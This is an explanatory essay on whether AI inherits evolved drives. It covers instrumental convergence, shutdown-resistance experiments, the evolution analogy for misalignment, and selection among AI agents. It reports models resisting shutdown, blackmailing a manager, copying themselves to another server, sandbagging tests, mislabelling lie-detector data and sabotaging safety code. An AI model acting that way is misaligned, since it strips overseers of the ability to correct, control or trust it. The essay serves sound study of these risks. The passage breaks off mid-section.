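The main reply to Zador and LeCun develops this possibility. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give a capable agent reason to survive and gain resources. Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed the idea, which has four steps:

1. An agent chooses actions according to how much they help it reach its goal.
2. For most goals, the agent is less likely to succeed if someone switches it off first.
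3. A capable agent can foresee this, and may be able to prevent it.
4. So the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown, unless something else it is trying to achieve outweighs that reason.

Similar reasoning applies to acquiring money or computing power, and to stopping people from changing the agent's goal.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the idea with a robot that fetches coffee. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, an online exchange that followed the 2019 article, he imagined that a human might switch the robot off, and that the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that the human will otherwise stop it with probability *p*, and that pressing the button costs it *c* on the same scale:

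value of leaving the human alone = 1 − *p*

value of pressing the button = 1 − *c*

The robot does better by pressing the button whenever *p* is greater than *c*. In Russell's example only coffee counts, so *c* is zero and even a tiny chance of shutdown gives the robot a reason to press the button, without any fear, hatred or survival instinct.

LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards. If the designer sets a penalty of 0.5 for harming a human, for instance, the robot will leave the human alone even when it expects to be shut down 5 per cent of the time. He added that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that people could correct its objectives later or build other machines to stop it. Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky because they fight back. This risk also raises *c*, but by less if the robot expects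 to win.

Russell doubted that designers could foresee everything that needs a penalty. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

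By then, the debate was about whether engineers could choose good objectives and correct bad ones, and whether AI had evolved no longer mattered. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, later complained on his website TurnTrout that the participants should have discussed how likely AI is to seek power. Russell's example shows that AI can seek power without a survival instinct, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

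Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a stronger claim in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Even if nobody tells it to survive, he said, "it will derive this goal".

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in the same article that a person sent for coffee doesn't start hoarding resources to make sure that nobody can stop them. But people are a poor test of what a machine with one aim would do, because they have many other aims and already have an evolved fear of death.

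The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks an AI would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, which has to keep itself going and could fail at any moment. He may be right, but an AI could protect itself without caring about survival. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

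Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, identifies two more serious gaps. An AI may have several goals, and one of them, such as respect for what people want, could give it a reason to allow the shutdown. The argument also has to cover situations in which the AI's actions would cause a catastrophe, which would defeat many of the goals an AI might have. So although it is fairly safe to say that survival is useful for most goals, one also needs to know what else AIs value, and how much, to conclude that most of them would resist shutdown when it mattered.

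### Boudry's answer

Maarten Boudry argues in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026; full text at Human Progress) that instrumental convergence relies on the wrong idea of a goal. Evolved creatures, he says, pursue their goals in every situation, whereas a program's goals are narrow and temporary. For example, no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate. He recommends that developers give AI only conditional goals, such as doing a task while it is running and subject to further instructions. He adds that they could reduce the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown.

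The chess program is weak evidence about more capable systems. It evaluates only positions on the board, so it cannot plan against being unplugged. An agent that reads a company's emails can find out that someone intends to switch it off.

Conditional goals are a better answer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent shutdown. Thorstad explains that one of these assumptions is that the agent doesn't mind whether it has tampered with its off switch. Boudry's proposed penalty would make the agent averse to tampering itself, so the theorem would no longer apply. Thorstad compares an obedient AI to his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when asked. Dogs evolved, so even a creature with a survival instinct can have preferences that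 give way to a request.

It is difficult to give a modern AI such a goal because nobody writes a language model's goals line by line. Developers reward good behaviour and hope the model learns the intended rule, but training can distort the goal. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, argues that today's language models have no final goal of their own and instead contain their users' goals, which are always changing. If so, the classic argument doesn't apply to the model as a whole, but it could still apply to an agent working on one user's long task.

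Estep also points out that companies already protect their AI systems from attack and supply them with more energy and computing power. An AI could therefore gain a great deal of influence without wanting to survive.

### Drives copied from people

The second reply to Zador and LeCun is that AI can acquire traits that evolution produced without evolving itself. Developers train language models on text written by people, who want to live and often want power. A model that learns to predict what people write also learns how they plead, bargain and lie when they are in danger. Drexler calls this the mimicry channel. He thinks habits learned this way depend on the situation and are easier to change than an animal's instincts.

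The two replies lead to different predictions. If a model resists shutdown only because it has a job to finish, it should stop resisting when the job is done or when someone else can take over. If it is copying people, it might resist in any situation like those in which people fight for their lives, whether or not resisting helps with the job.

Copying could also explain why a model would protect others. According to Fortune (2026), University of California researchers found that some models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned this from human writing, but also considered that they might be generally averse to harming other agents.

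### Tests of shutdown during a task

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown experiments in 2025. As Thorstad describes them, the researchers gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

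The researchers had told these models to finish the problems, so the results might show only that the models followed one instruction rather than another. When they told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown had priority over everything else.

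Researchers at Google's AI laboratory examined a similar test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They ran each version 1,000 times with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure:

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Finish the problems; a shutdown warning then appears | 7% |
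| The same, but allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the problems, with clear directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

The clearer instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs. The researchers concluded that the models were trying to finish an assignment and were unsure which instruction took priority.

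Threatening to wipe Gemini made no difference, which is strong evidence that these models did not value survival for its own sake in this test. The result doesn't rule out rare exceptions, which might not appear even in 1,000 runs.

The result is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. A system that resists only to finish its task should stop resisting once the task is done, as happened here. A commenter on the study similarly argued that the models had recognised that shutdown would get in their way but gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that this was a narrow form of instrumental convergence, tied to one task, and not a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter expected such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, a prediction this experiment could not test.

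### Anthropic's blackmail scenario

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models for what it called agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that a model chooses for itself while working for an organisation. In the best-known scenario, the model read in a company's emails that a manager planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and several other models often responded with blackmail.

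According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *SurvAIval*, the study also found that rules against such behaviour made blackmail less common but didn't prevent it. It found too that the threat of replacement could lead to harmful actions even when the model's goal didn't conflict with the company's. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain the second finding very well, since a successor could carry on with the same work. The behaviour looks more like what a threatened person might do in a thriller.

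### Newer results from 2026

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should upgrade its AI, and showed them test scores on which the newer system did slightly better. Each model judged the same case twice, once in the role of the existing system and once as the proposed replacement. A model showed bias if it recommended keeping the old system when it played the old system, and switching when it played the new one.

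Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 cases. The rate was 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test doesn't clearly separate self-preservation from loyalty to an assigned role, because a salesperson might show the same bias. Letting models reason for longer generally reduced the bias. In one pair of related models, the rate was 33.2 per cent for the version trained to reason and 76.6 per cent for the other. If models were working out for themselves that they needed to survive, one might expect more reasoning to increase the bias.

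In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave agents realistic tasks in which they could break a rule to get ahead, and the agents rarely did. Making the shortcut more useful for the task affected their behavior more than telling them that their existence was at stake, as instrumental convergence would predict. But the researchers found no direct evidence that the agents were making coherent plans against their users.

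In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported tests in which a simulated person talked with an agent and gave it a decision to make about itself, such as whether to shut down, give up access to a system or report its own mistake. The researchers checked the agent's actions as well as its words. Across 15 models, 142 scenarios and 6,944 runs, agents showed self-preservation 26.4 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for its Gemini 3.1 Pro.

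These figures depend on a broad definition that includes cases where the agent protested and then complied, or handed the decision back to the human. But in 70 per cent of the cases that counted, what the human needed never happened. In 35 per cent, the agent promised to take the step and then didn't.

To find out what the agents were protecting, the researchers changed who or what would bear the cost:

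| The agent's task | Result when the agent itself was at stake | Result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | Mislabelled deceptive ones 21% of the time if the detector would monitor the agent | 7% if it would monitor another agent or a person |
| Take a knowledge test | Answered wrongly on purpose in 24% of runs if a high score meant deletion | 5% if the score had no such consequence |
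| Carry out a cost cut | Resisted in 51% of runs if the cut would remove the agent | 64% if it would remove an ordinary tool |
| Uninstall itself | Resisted in 10% of runs | 54% if its memory also held a clinic's only copy of its notes |

The lie detector and the knowledge test suggest that some agents treat threats to themselves differently. The other two tasks show that agents often resist for the sake of the work or other people. Both replies to Zador and LeCun therefore have some support. When a restricted mode replaced permanent deletion, agents cited their own fate in 3 per cent of runs, down from 10 per cent, but still cited the task in 12 per cent.

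It is unclear how far any of this applies outside the laboratory. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating means that the evidence points towards self-preservation but has serious flaws, mainly because artificial tests may not predict behaviour in real use. It does not mean that the danger is improbable. The review covered systems available by mid-2025, so it doesn't settle how the models of late 2026 behave.

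### Does it matter if the model is playing a role?

A common objection to these experiments is that the models were acting out a story. Boudry, in the essay on Human Progress, describes the blackmail scenario as ham-fisted. Every detail pointed to blackmail, and sympathetic colleagues wrote about the coming shutdown as if a friend were about to die. A model trained on thousands of thrillers can predict that such a scene continues with blackmail.

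Quanta Magazine raises a similar problem with an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Hinton told an audience that a chatbot facing replacement in the experiment had copied itself to another server and really didn't want anyone to shut it down. But the researchers had instructed it to achieve its goal at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered.

The objection is a good reason not to conclude that models fear death. But if the models had been performing for their testers, one might expect them to behave most dramatically when they recognised a test. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. This comparison isn't conclusive, because nobody assigned those beliefs at random, and saying "this is real" could be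 part of the performance. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in a test, self-preservation fell only from 68 to 60 per cent.

Whether an AI agent is only playing a role makes little difference to the person it harms. Unlike an actor on stage, an agent with the password to a bank account moves real money when it acts out emptying the account. Mitchell, who is sceptical of stories about AI wanting to survive, told Quanta that systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". Boudry agrees that current agents are too unpredictable to have free access to anyone's email or money.

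The reason a model resists shutdown matters for predicting and preventing harm. If the model is playing a role, its behaviour depends on cues, so developers could make resistance rarer by changing the training data or avoiding situations that resemble a thriller. A role would also be a poor basis for a patient plan to take over the world, because it might change with the next conversation. Resistance is harder to fix if the model resists because shutdown really does interfere with its task. Such a model could find new ways to resist in situations that resemble no story, and it might get better at this as it became more capable.

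### What the lack of an evolutionary past shows

AI did not evolve, which is a good reason not to assume that it shares the drives of animals. A hungry wolf looks for food and protects itself without being given a task. A language model does nothing between requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown as soon as it had finished its problems. Zador and LeCun were right to say that anyone who expects AI to seek power because humans do needs a better argument.

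But knowing that AI did not evolve is almost useless for telling a safe AI from a dangerous one. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation sixteen times as often as Gemini 4 Argon, and neither evolved. Even Boudry expects a strong survival drive in any AI that later escapes human control and begins to evolve. For existing systems, it is more useful to know how developers trained them, what tasks they have, and whether shutdown would interfere with those tasks.

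## Human evolution as evidence that trained AI will not want what its makers intended

Zador and LeCun's reassurance depends on AI serving whatever goals people set for it. But a second argument from evolution is that developers could train an AI towards a good goal and still end up with a system that wants something else, because something similar happened when natural selection shaped humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* retells their story of two aliens who try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One alien reasons that natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and its relatives'. It therefore expects humans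 to eat only nourishing food and to have sex only to produce children. The other expects humans to want things that used to go along with fitness, such as tasty food, and to keep wanting them even after they understand evolution. The second alien is right, since people eat sucralose, a sweetener with no calories, and use contraception.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the preferences of a mature AI will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They also expect such an AI to kill everyone, but that prediction depends on instrumental convergence. The comparison with evolution supports only the claim that training will produce a misaligned AI, one that pursues ends its makers did not intend.

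*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described the problem in general terms. Developers score a system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system until it scores well. If the system develops its own goal, that goal only has to produce good scores in the situations that came up during training. Hubinger and colleagues called the task of making the system's goal match the score "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" is the separate task of choosing a score that reflects what the developers want.

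Rob Bensinger, who also works at the institute, says in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that evolution illustrates how the link between what a process rewards and what the resulting mind wants is "complex and contingent by default". This is narrower than the argument critics often take it to be, that evolution failed with humans, so engineers will fail with AI, and Bensinger rejects that reading. To get from the narrower point to their much stronger conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares add that some of the resulting problems will stay hidden until it is too late and that others will be very hard to fix.

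### How well does training match evolution?

Most AI training uses gradient descent, a method that repeatedly nudges a network's adjustable numbers in whatever direction improves its score. The comparison with evolution has five parts, and some match better than others:

| Part | Human evolution | AI training | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Fair: both take small steps, but training calculates each step, while selection depends on chance mutations |
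| What counts as success | Leaving copies of genes | Doing well on tasks that developers choose | Fair: developers can change the tasks when they dislike the results |
| What the process changes | The genome | Every adjustable number in the network | Poor |
| Resulting mind | A brain that learns most of what it knows after birth | The trained network itself | Poor, at least for systems that learn little after training |
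| New surroundings | Supermarkets and pharmacies | Situations that did not come up in training | Good, though developers can test some of them in advance |

Buckman defends the first match in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. Under a few assumptions, an evolving trait changes, on average, in the direction that raises fitness fastest. Gradient descent works the same way, but far more efficiently. He admits that the comparison is weaker in other ways. For example, large language models already have more adjustable numbers than human DNA could hold.

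Evolution differs most from AI training in what it changes. Selection acts on the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information and nothing that a person learns during life. It can influence behaviour only by building a brain that then learns for itself. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) compares this to training an algorithm that then trains a network. The final network may well have quirks that the score used to train the algorithm didn't predict, but this is poor evidence about what happens when developers train the network directly.

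The genome's limits also help explain why people don't aim at fitness. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that to make people do so, genes would have had to build a brain that reliably wanted something very abstract, whatever it learned while growing up. People took thousands of years to come up with the concept of genetic fitness, whereas a language model can already explain both that concept and what its developers want it to do. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats this as an advantage for training but adds that understanding a goal doesn't mean adopting it. For example, a model could learn its developers' rules word for word and still act like a villain from a story it has read.

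AI training could come to resemble human evolution more closely. In a comment on *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Charlie Steiner noted that future systems may do much more of their learning after training. Developers would then be shaping a learner, as evolution did, and would have less direct control over what it learned.

### Was fitness ever the target?

Some critics object that natural selection never aimed at fitness, so humans can't have missed the target. On this view, fitness only measures how strongly selection favours something else.

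Suppose a breeder likes pale moths. One gene affects colour, and it has a pale version and a dark version. Each moth carries two copies of the gene. Of the breeder's 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds all 36 of the palest moths, 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest, and each of them passes on 100 copies of the gene. The pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. A version's fitness is the number of copies after breeding divided by the number before:

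fitness of the pale version = 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45

fitness of the dark version = 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5

The breeder was selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say he was trying to produce fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting. When soot blackened English cities, pale moths became easy to see, birds ate them, and dark moths came to outnumber them. When the air cleared, pale moths became common again. The fitter moths did better both times, but selection favoured dark colouring the first time and pale colouring the second.

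*The Standard Analogy* is a fictional debate between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir. Simplicia observes that farmers breed cows for milk, and nobody insists that they are really breeding them for fitness. By that standard, selection shaped humans to find mates, gather food, make allies and avoid disease, and people still want to do all of these things.

Foragers were limiting the size of their families long before modern contraception arrived, sometimes by killing newborns. Anthropologists who studied the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 54 infanticides among 141 births. Children have always competed with other things people want. Farmers, who can put children to work, usually have more children than foragers do. If human wants have stayed this stable, an AI that developers reward for caring about people might keep caring about them as it becomes more capable.

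The main reply is that selection favoured dark moths because they survived and reproduced better, so reproduction explains the whole series of colour changes, which no single colour does. Although human drives have stayed the same, their effects have changed. A taste for sweetness once led people to ripe fruit, and now it also leads them to diet drinks.

Developers mostly care about effects, so this reply has some force. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for answers that users like, hoping that users will prefer true ones. The chatbot may learn to please users and keep doing so even when this means agreeing with someone's delusions. In one sense the company got what it trained for, but the chatbot still misleads people. The critics have shown that trained habits can last, but developers still have to choose habits whose effects will be good in new situations.

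The sweetener sucralose is a weak example. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that it brings people closer to evolution's supposed goal. Avoiding some calories may well help people survive where sugar is cheap and obesity is common. Contraception is a better example because its purpose is to prevent reproduction.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the weakest version of the argument, that a process can select minds by one criterion and produce minds that aim at something else. The disagreement is about how often this happens and how bad the results are.

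### Did evolution succeed with humans?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are a great success by evolution's standard, which is how widely they have spread their genes. Humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. Few people consciously try to spread their genes, but Cannell thinks only the result matters. In his view, the human equivalent of an AI catastrophe would have been extinction soon after our ancestors became clever. If intelligence commonly led to extinction, he adds, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants.

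Commenters replied that he was using the wrong measure. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. A gene that made its carriers leave slightly more offspring than their neighbours would spread through the population even if each copy slightly reduced everyone's fertility and the species eventually died out. By the relative measure, someone who could raise six children and chooses to have one is doing badly, however many humans there are.

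Cannell answered that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans succeed by any reasonable measure. He is right that people can ignore fitness and still score very highly. Once they had farming and medicine, their wish for food, safety and living children was enough. This is evidence against the claim that a mind with the wrong goal must produce a disastrous result.

The missing ruins are much weaker evidence. We would expect to find none if intelligent species rarely destroy themselves, but also if no other species on Earth ever became intelligent enough to build a city. Human success so far is also a single, recent case. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in many rich countries, where people have the most control over how many children they have. Some commenters expect groups with larger families to reverse the decline, and others doubt that evolution can keep up with cultural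 change.

### The sharp left turn

Human abilities increased enormously in a tiny fraction of the time evolution took to produce the human brain. Soares calls a similar event in AI a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. In his words, "its alignment properties are revealed to be shallow". If this happened, tests on the earlier, weaker system would have given developers false confidence.

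Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had a special cause. In most animals, nearly everything that an individual learns disappears when it dies, and only genes carry over. Humans began to pass on what they had learned through culture. Pope estimates how much difference this made:

1. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation. Evolution makes one.
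2. Suppose that only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in the culture.
3. Culture still accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does.

On this account, brains had been learning very fast all along, and culture stopped the results from being lost. AI developers have no comparable loss to prevent, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Pope says that to repeat the human leap for the same reasons, they would have to build a learner whose own objective did not include human values, then give it billions of times more computation than the process that built it and let it run unsupervised. He thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about making AI more capable.

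If Pope is right, the human leap would have happened whether or not AI is prone to sudden leaps, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. He still thinks AI could advance very quickly, because AI systems could help with AI research or seek out their own training data. But he expects both to produce a smaller jump than culture did for humans, and he points out that developers can study them in existing systems.

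The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope sets an unreasonable standard of evidence by dismissing a historical case entirely once he has found a cause that doesn't directly apply to AI. Mowshowitz doubts that sceptics reason this way about anything else. He argues that if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, most of us would find that reassuring about AI, so the opposite observation should worry us at least a little. He also thinks that AI systems helping to train other AI systems would closely resemble people teaching other people, which is Pope's own explanation for the leap in human capabilities.

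Other critics dispute Pope's history. Many animals learn from their parents, and in monkeys about a tenth of the nerve cells in certain brain areas respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, and animals could already do it, why did it make such a large difference only in humans? Perhaps culture itself was the important change. Once ideas such as making fire could spread from person to person and improve along the way, a second, much faster kind of evolution began. Or perhaps our ancestors happened to find some small but powerful trick that made the rest possible.

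Pope replies that copying a parent gives each generation only a fixed head start. A young chimpanzee can learn to crack nuts as well as its mother, but the next generation begins from about the same level. Human culture builds on itself, so the gains keep growing. This explains how animals could imitate one another for millions of years without developing a civilisation, though it doesn't explain why human culture started to accumulate.

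The claim that evolution provides no evidence is too strong, because it requires more certainty about the human past than anyone has. But not knowing what caused the leap in human abilities is a poor reason to expect a similar leap in AI. At most, human evolution shows that a process that improves minds gradually has once led to a very sudden change in what those minds could do.

### Children and dogs as alternative comparisons

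Barnett and colleagues, like Pope, think that a growing child resembles an AI in training much more closely than an evolving species does. A child's brain changes its own connections in response to experience, and gradient descent likewise adjusts the network that will produce the behaviour. For example, they say that someone who grows up in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

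The example is well chosen, since children almost always pick up their parents' language but often reject their religion or politics. Children also have inborn rewards that no parent can switch off. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that people can enjoy bullying others or getting away with a lie, which makes it harder to raise a kind child. AI developers can choose what to reward, so in this respect they are more like animal breeders than like parents.

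Dogs are the most encouraging result of domestication by breeding. Over about 10,000 years they have become calmer than wolves, with smaller adrenal glands, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. We should expect trained AI to be fairly friendly if training resembles dog breeding, but to have strange and unforeseen wants if it resembles natural selection.

Breeders do get surprises, however. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir mentions hens selected for laying the most eggs in their coop. This favoured aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. When researchers selected insects for small populations, hoping they would breed less, the insects ate one another's larvae. Simplicia replies that anyone who thought carefully about what they were rewarding could have predicted both failures. That may be true, but the people who ran those programmes evidently didn't predict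 them.

Dogs are also much less intelligent than their owners. Even *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, which is hopeful about AI, raises the possibility that a superintelligent dog might replace people with ideal owners who played with it all day. A creature's affection for the humans it depends on for food is not much evidence of how it would treat them if it no longer needed them.

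### Testing and correcting

Evolution had no foresight, whereas AI developers can look for problems and fix them. The philosopher William MacAskill made this the centre of his criticism of the book. Developers can test a model in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour. They can shape it in much finer detail than selection shapes an animal, and can partly see what is happening inside it. They can also train it not to seek power, while natural selection often rewarded animals for doing so.

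Barnett and colleagues add that engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing them, finding faults and improving the next version. They say language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way. They expect a long middle stage in which AI systems, like a large company such as Microsoft, can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. This would give people time to notice problems and correct them.

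In his reply, Bensinger grants that developers have tools that evolution lacked but doubts that the tools are good enough. He says that companies tend to fix symptoms without understanding the cause, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English might comply when the user switches to Portuguese. He also doubts that slow progress would help much. If a ruler tries to prevent a coup by giving a general only one new soldier a day, there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed, and the general's earlier loyalty is weak evidence about what will happen then.

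This is the best argument for thinking that testing might fail, and it doesn't depend on evolution. How worrying it is depends on whether a system that would turn on people once it was powerful would show any sign of this while it was weak. Barnett and colleagues observe that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers have trained these systems to sound friendly, so friendly words reveal little about what the systems would do with more power. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings biscuits to the office is planning to poison everyone.

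Friendliness in ordinary conversation is only modest evidence of good aims, because a model with bad aims could behave the same way. But friendly behaviour also doesn't support a theory that predicts friendliness now and disaster later. That theory needs other evidence, such as signs that models behave worse when they have more freedom or when there is no sign that anyone is watching.

MacAskill has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on how one defines it, and wants governments to be able to slow development down. But he asks how Yudkowsky and Soares can be so confident that testing, correction and help from AI systems will all be insufficient. Human evolution involved none of these safeguards, so the comparison with it can't justify that confidence.

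### Experiments on what AI learns in training

The argument does not need evolution. Bensinger restates it using only AI, arguing that training for success tends to produce a mixture of drives that happen to work well together in training, that current models show signs of such a mixture, and that developers don't understand it well enough to remove its causes. Researchers can test parts of this version directly.

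An early test used CoinRun, a simple video game. In 2022, according to *IABIED Book Review*, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin, which they always placed at the end of the level. When they later moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked it up. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so nothing had favoured the intended goal.

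CoinRun shows that the weak version of the argument applies to machines as well as to animals. It also suggests moving the coin around during training as a remedy. That is easy in a small game but harder when developers don't know which coincidences a model might be relying on.

Training can also produce what the developers intended. Simplicia's favourite example is a network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They examined its inner workings and found that it had learned a genuine method of modular addition. She concludes that whether people get what they train for depends on the task and the method.

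Anthropic reported a more serious failure in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that it appeared to pass its tests. They then trained the model on real Anthropic programming tasks that could be passed by cheating in these ways. As expected, it learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help with research on AI safety, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

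This result supports Yudkowsky and Soares in two ways. The bad behaviour spread well beyond what the training had rewarded, and the first attempt to correct it worked only superficially. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated. Evolution could not have discovered or used a remedy like this, which worked by weakening a connection the model had apparently learned between cheating and being bad.

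Results from 2026 also suggest that outcomes depend heavily on how developers train a model. Zhang and colleagues found a sixteenfold gap in self-preservation between two of Google's models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training always fails in much the same way. But even the better model sometimes protected itself, which Google presumably didn't want.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that when models blackmail, flatter or cheat, these look more like habits picked up from people than like the alien drives that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, because all three are familiar human vices. This matters for predicting what AI will do, since people know a great deal about human vices. It is less reassuring about the danger, because, as a commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay observed, a human who became superintelligent might also be disastrous for everyone else.

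### How much does the evolutionary case add?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares this argument to estimating the casualties of a war. Before the war starts, it makes sense to look at how many people died in earlier wars. Once reports arrive from the war itself, even poor ones matter far more. In 2005, when nobody had trained anything like a modern language model, evolution may have been among the best evidence available. Today researchers can train a model, change one feature of the training and see what happens.

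The human case now adds little evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that training very capable AI usually leads to serious misalignment. If it does, the probability that evolved humans would not aim at fitness might be 99 per cent. If it doesn't, that probability might still be 90 per cent, because a genome could hardly have given people such an abstract goal. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, and their estimate rises from 50 per cent to about 52.

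Someone who thinks the genome's limits matter less would get a larger number. Doomimir also has a good reason not to discard the case entirely, since human evolution is the only example of a process like this producing a general intelligence that went on to transform its surroundings. Experiments on current models can't yet show what happens after an AI becomes more powerful than the people who trained it. But humans are only one example, and evolution shaped them through a genome, without tests or corrections, so this one case can't show how often the same thing would happen to an AI whose developers were watching for it.

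## The argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI

In the argument about contraception, natural selection is only an analogy for AI training. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, thinks natural selection will also act on AI systems themselves. If he is right, Zador and LeCun's reassurance starts from a false premise, because future AI systems will have ancestors that competed.

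In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He also argues that it may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the measures people take to keep AI safe. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if many developers build unselfish ones.

### How selection could act on AI

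Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Hendrycks, who takes these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, expects AI agents to meet all of them:

- **Variation:** companies, armies and private users want different things, so there will be many agents with different goals, abilities and restrictions.
- **Inheritance:** developers adjust existing models, reuse their designs and training data, and imitate competitors.
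- **Difference in reproduction:** people copy systems that are cheap, accurate or popular, and abandon the rest.

He gives web browsers as an example. Google's Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs, while Internet Explorer got a reputation for being slow and insecure. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

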